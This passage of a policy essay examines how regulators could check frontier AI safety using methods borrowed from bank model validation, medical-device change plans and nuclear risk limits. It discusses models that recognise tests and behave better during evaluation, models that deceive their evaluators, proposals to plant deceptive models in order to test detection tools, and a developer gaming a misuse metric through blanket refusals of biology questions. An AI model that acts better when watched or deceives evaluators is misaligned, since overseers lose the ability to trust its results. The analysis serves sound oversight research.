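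However, shifting the burden of proof doesn't produce evidence that a model is safe. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which research on the internal workings of models had produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A regulator might have to choose between approving weak arguments and approving nothing. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* finds that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capabilities but harder to use. Developers could therefore commit to capability limits and safeguards that others can check, and explain separately why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

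Another problem is that models change faster than standards. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that an agent's risks shift whenever its underlying model, tools, credentials or surroundings change. The Berkeley profile's examples of frontier models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. The Berkeley centre followed it with a profile for agentic AI in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

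This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against control objectives. The objective on misuse could stay the same for years while the testers replace the pool of requests every few months. To keep the standard from slipping, they could run the old and new pools on the same model and check that the new pool is at least as hard. The developer should also repeat the test after any important change, since a yearly test could miss several new models.

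A developer can also meet a narrow metric while defeating its purpose. The easiest way to get no failures in 3,000 requests is to make the model refuse every question about biology. The developer would pass, but the model would also refuse to answer a doctor's question about a vaccine. To guard against this, the objective could include a second limit, such as refusing at most 2% of legitimate biology questions. Keeping the test requests hidden also helps. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers ask what perverse behaviour an AI system's objective might encourage, and regulators could ask the same about their own metrics. No set of metrics will cover everything, so someone also needs the authority to reject a release that meets every limit but still looks dangerous.

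The hardest objection to answer is that models may behave differently when they are being tested. If a model recognises 90% of the test requests as tests and behaves better than usual on those, only 300 of the 3,000 trials provide information about how it behaves in real use. The bound is then 1 in 100, ten times worse than the developer thinks. If the model recognises all of the requests as tests, none of the trials provide that information.

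It matters less for misuse if a model can recognise a test, because much of the protection comes from filters that are separate from the model, and testers can hide their requests among those of real users. The problem is much worse for tests of whether the model itself has harmful goals, since a model trying to pass would have a reason to look for signs of a test. To check the testers, Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers train 100 models, some deliberately deceptive but identical to the others in visible behaviour, and see whether the developer's tools can pick out the deceptive ones. This resembles planting weapons in airport X-ray images. The check would show whether the tools catch the kinds of deception that researchers know how to create, but a model might have learned a different kind.

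Raman and colleagues therefore treat a model's ability to substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators as an intolerable risk in itself. This is a sensible fallback. A bank would likewise stop relying on a model's validation results if it discovered that the model could alter them, even if those results showed the model to be accurate.

### Which methods carry over

The methods that transfer best specify who does the work, what records they keep and who can challenge them, none of which requires anyone to have seen a catastrophe.

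| Method | Where it comes from | Does it need outcome data? | Use for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners | Finance security profile | No | One person answers for each safeguard and can delay a release |
| Evidence lists | FS AI RMF | No | The developer keeps the same records for every model |
| Independent challenge | Bank model validation | No | Reviewers with no stake in the release try to prove the developer wrong |
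| Change plans agreed in advance | Medical devices | Not always; tests can set the limits | The developer and regulator agree which updates need a new review |
| Back-testing | Bank credit models | Yes | Frequent, minor misuse only |
| Local validation | Hospital prediction models | Yes | Ordinary tasks, such as a hospital's discharge summaries |
| Numerical limits on total risk | Nuclear power | Yes, at least for the parts | Rough estimates that people can argue about |

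Methods that need observed outcomes are still useful for common failures. A developer can count how often its filters miss fraud attempts that victims or banks later report, and compare the count with its forecast. But a good record on fraud is weak evidence about biological weapons, because the attackers, skills and safeguards may all differ.

Independent challenge carries over only if the reviewers have enough access and influence. A regulator could check their influence, as bank regulators did with validators, by asking an AI company for the last three releases that reviewers delayed or changed. If there were none, the reviewers might have found nothing wrong, but the regulator would have good reason to read their reports.

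Change plans may be the most useful method to borrow, because frontier developers update their models often. A plan could let a developer release a retrained version without a new review if it passes the misuse test on a fresh pool of requests within two attempts. The exemption would end if the model showed any sign of recognising the test or gained a major new tool. For example, giving the model control of laboratory equipment would require a new review even if the model itself had not changed.
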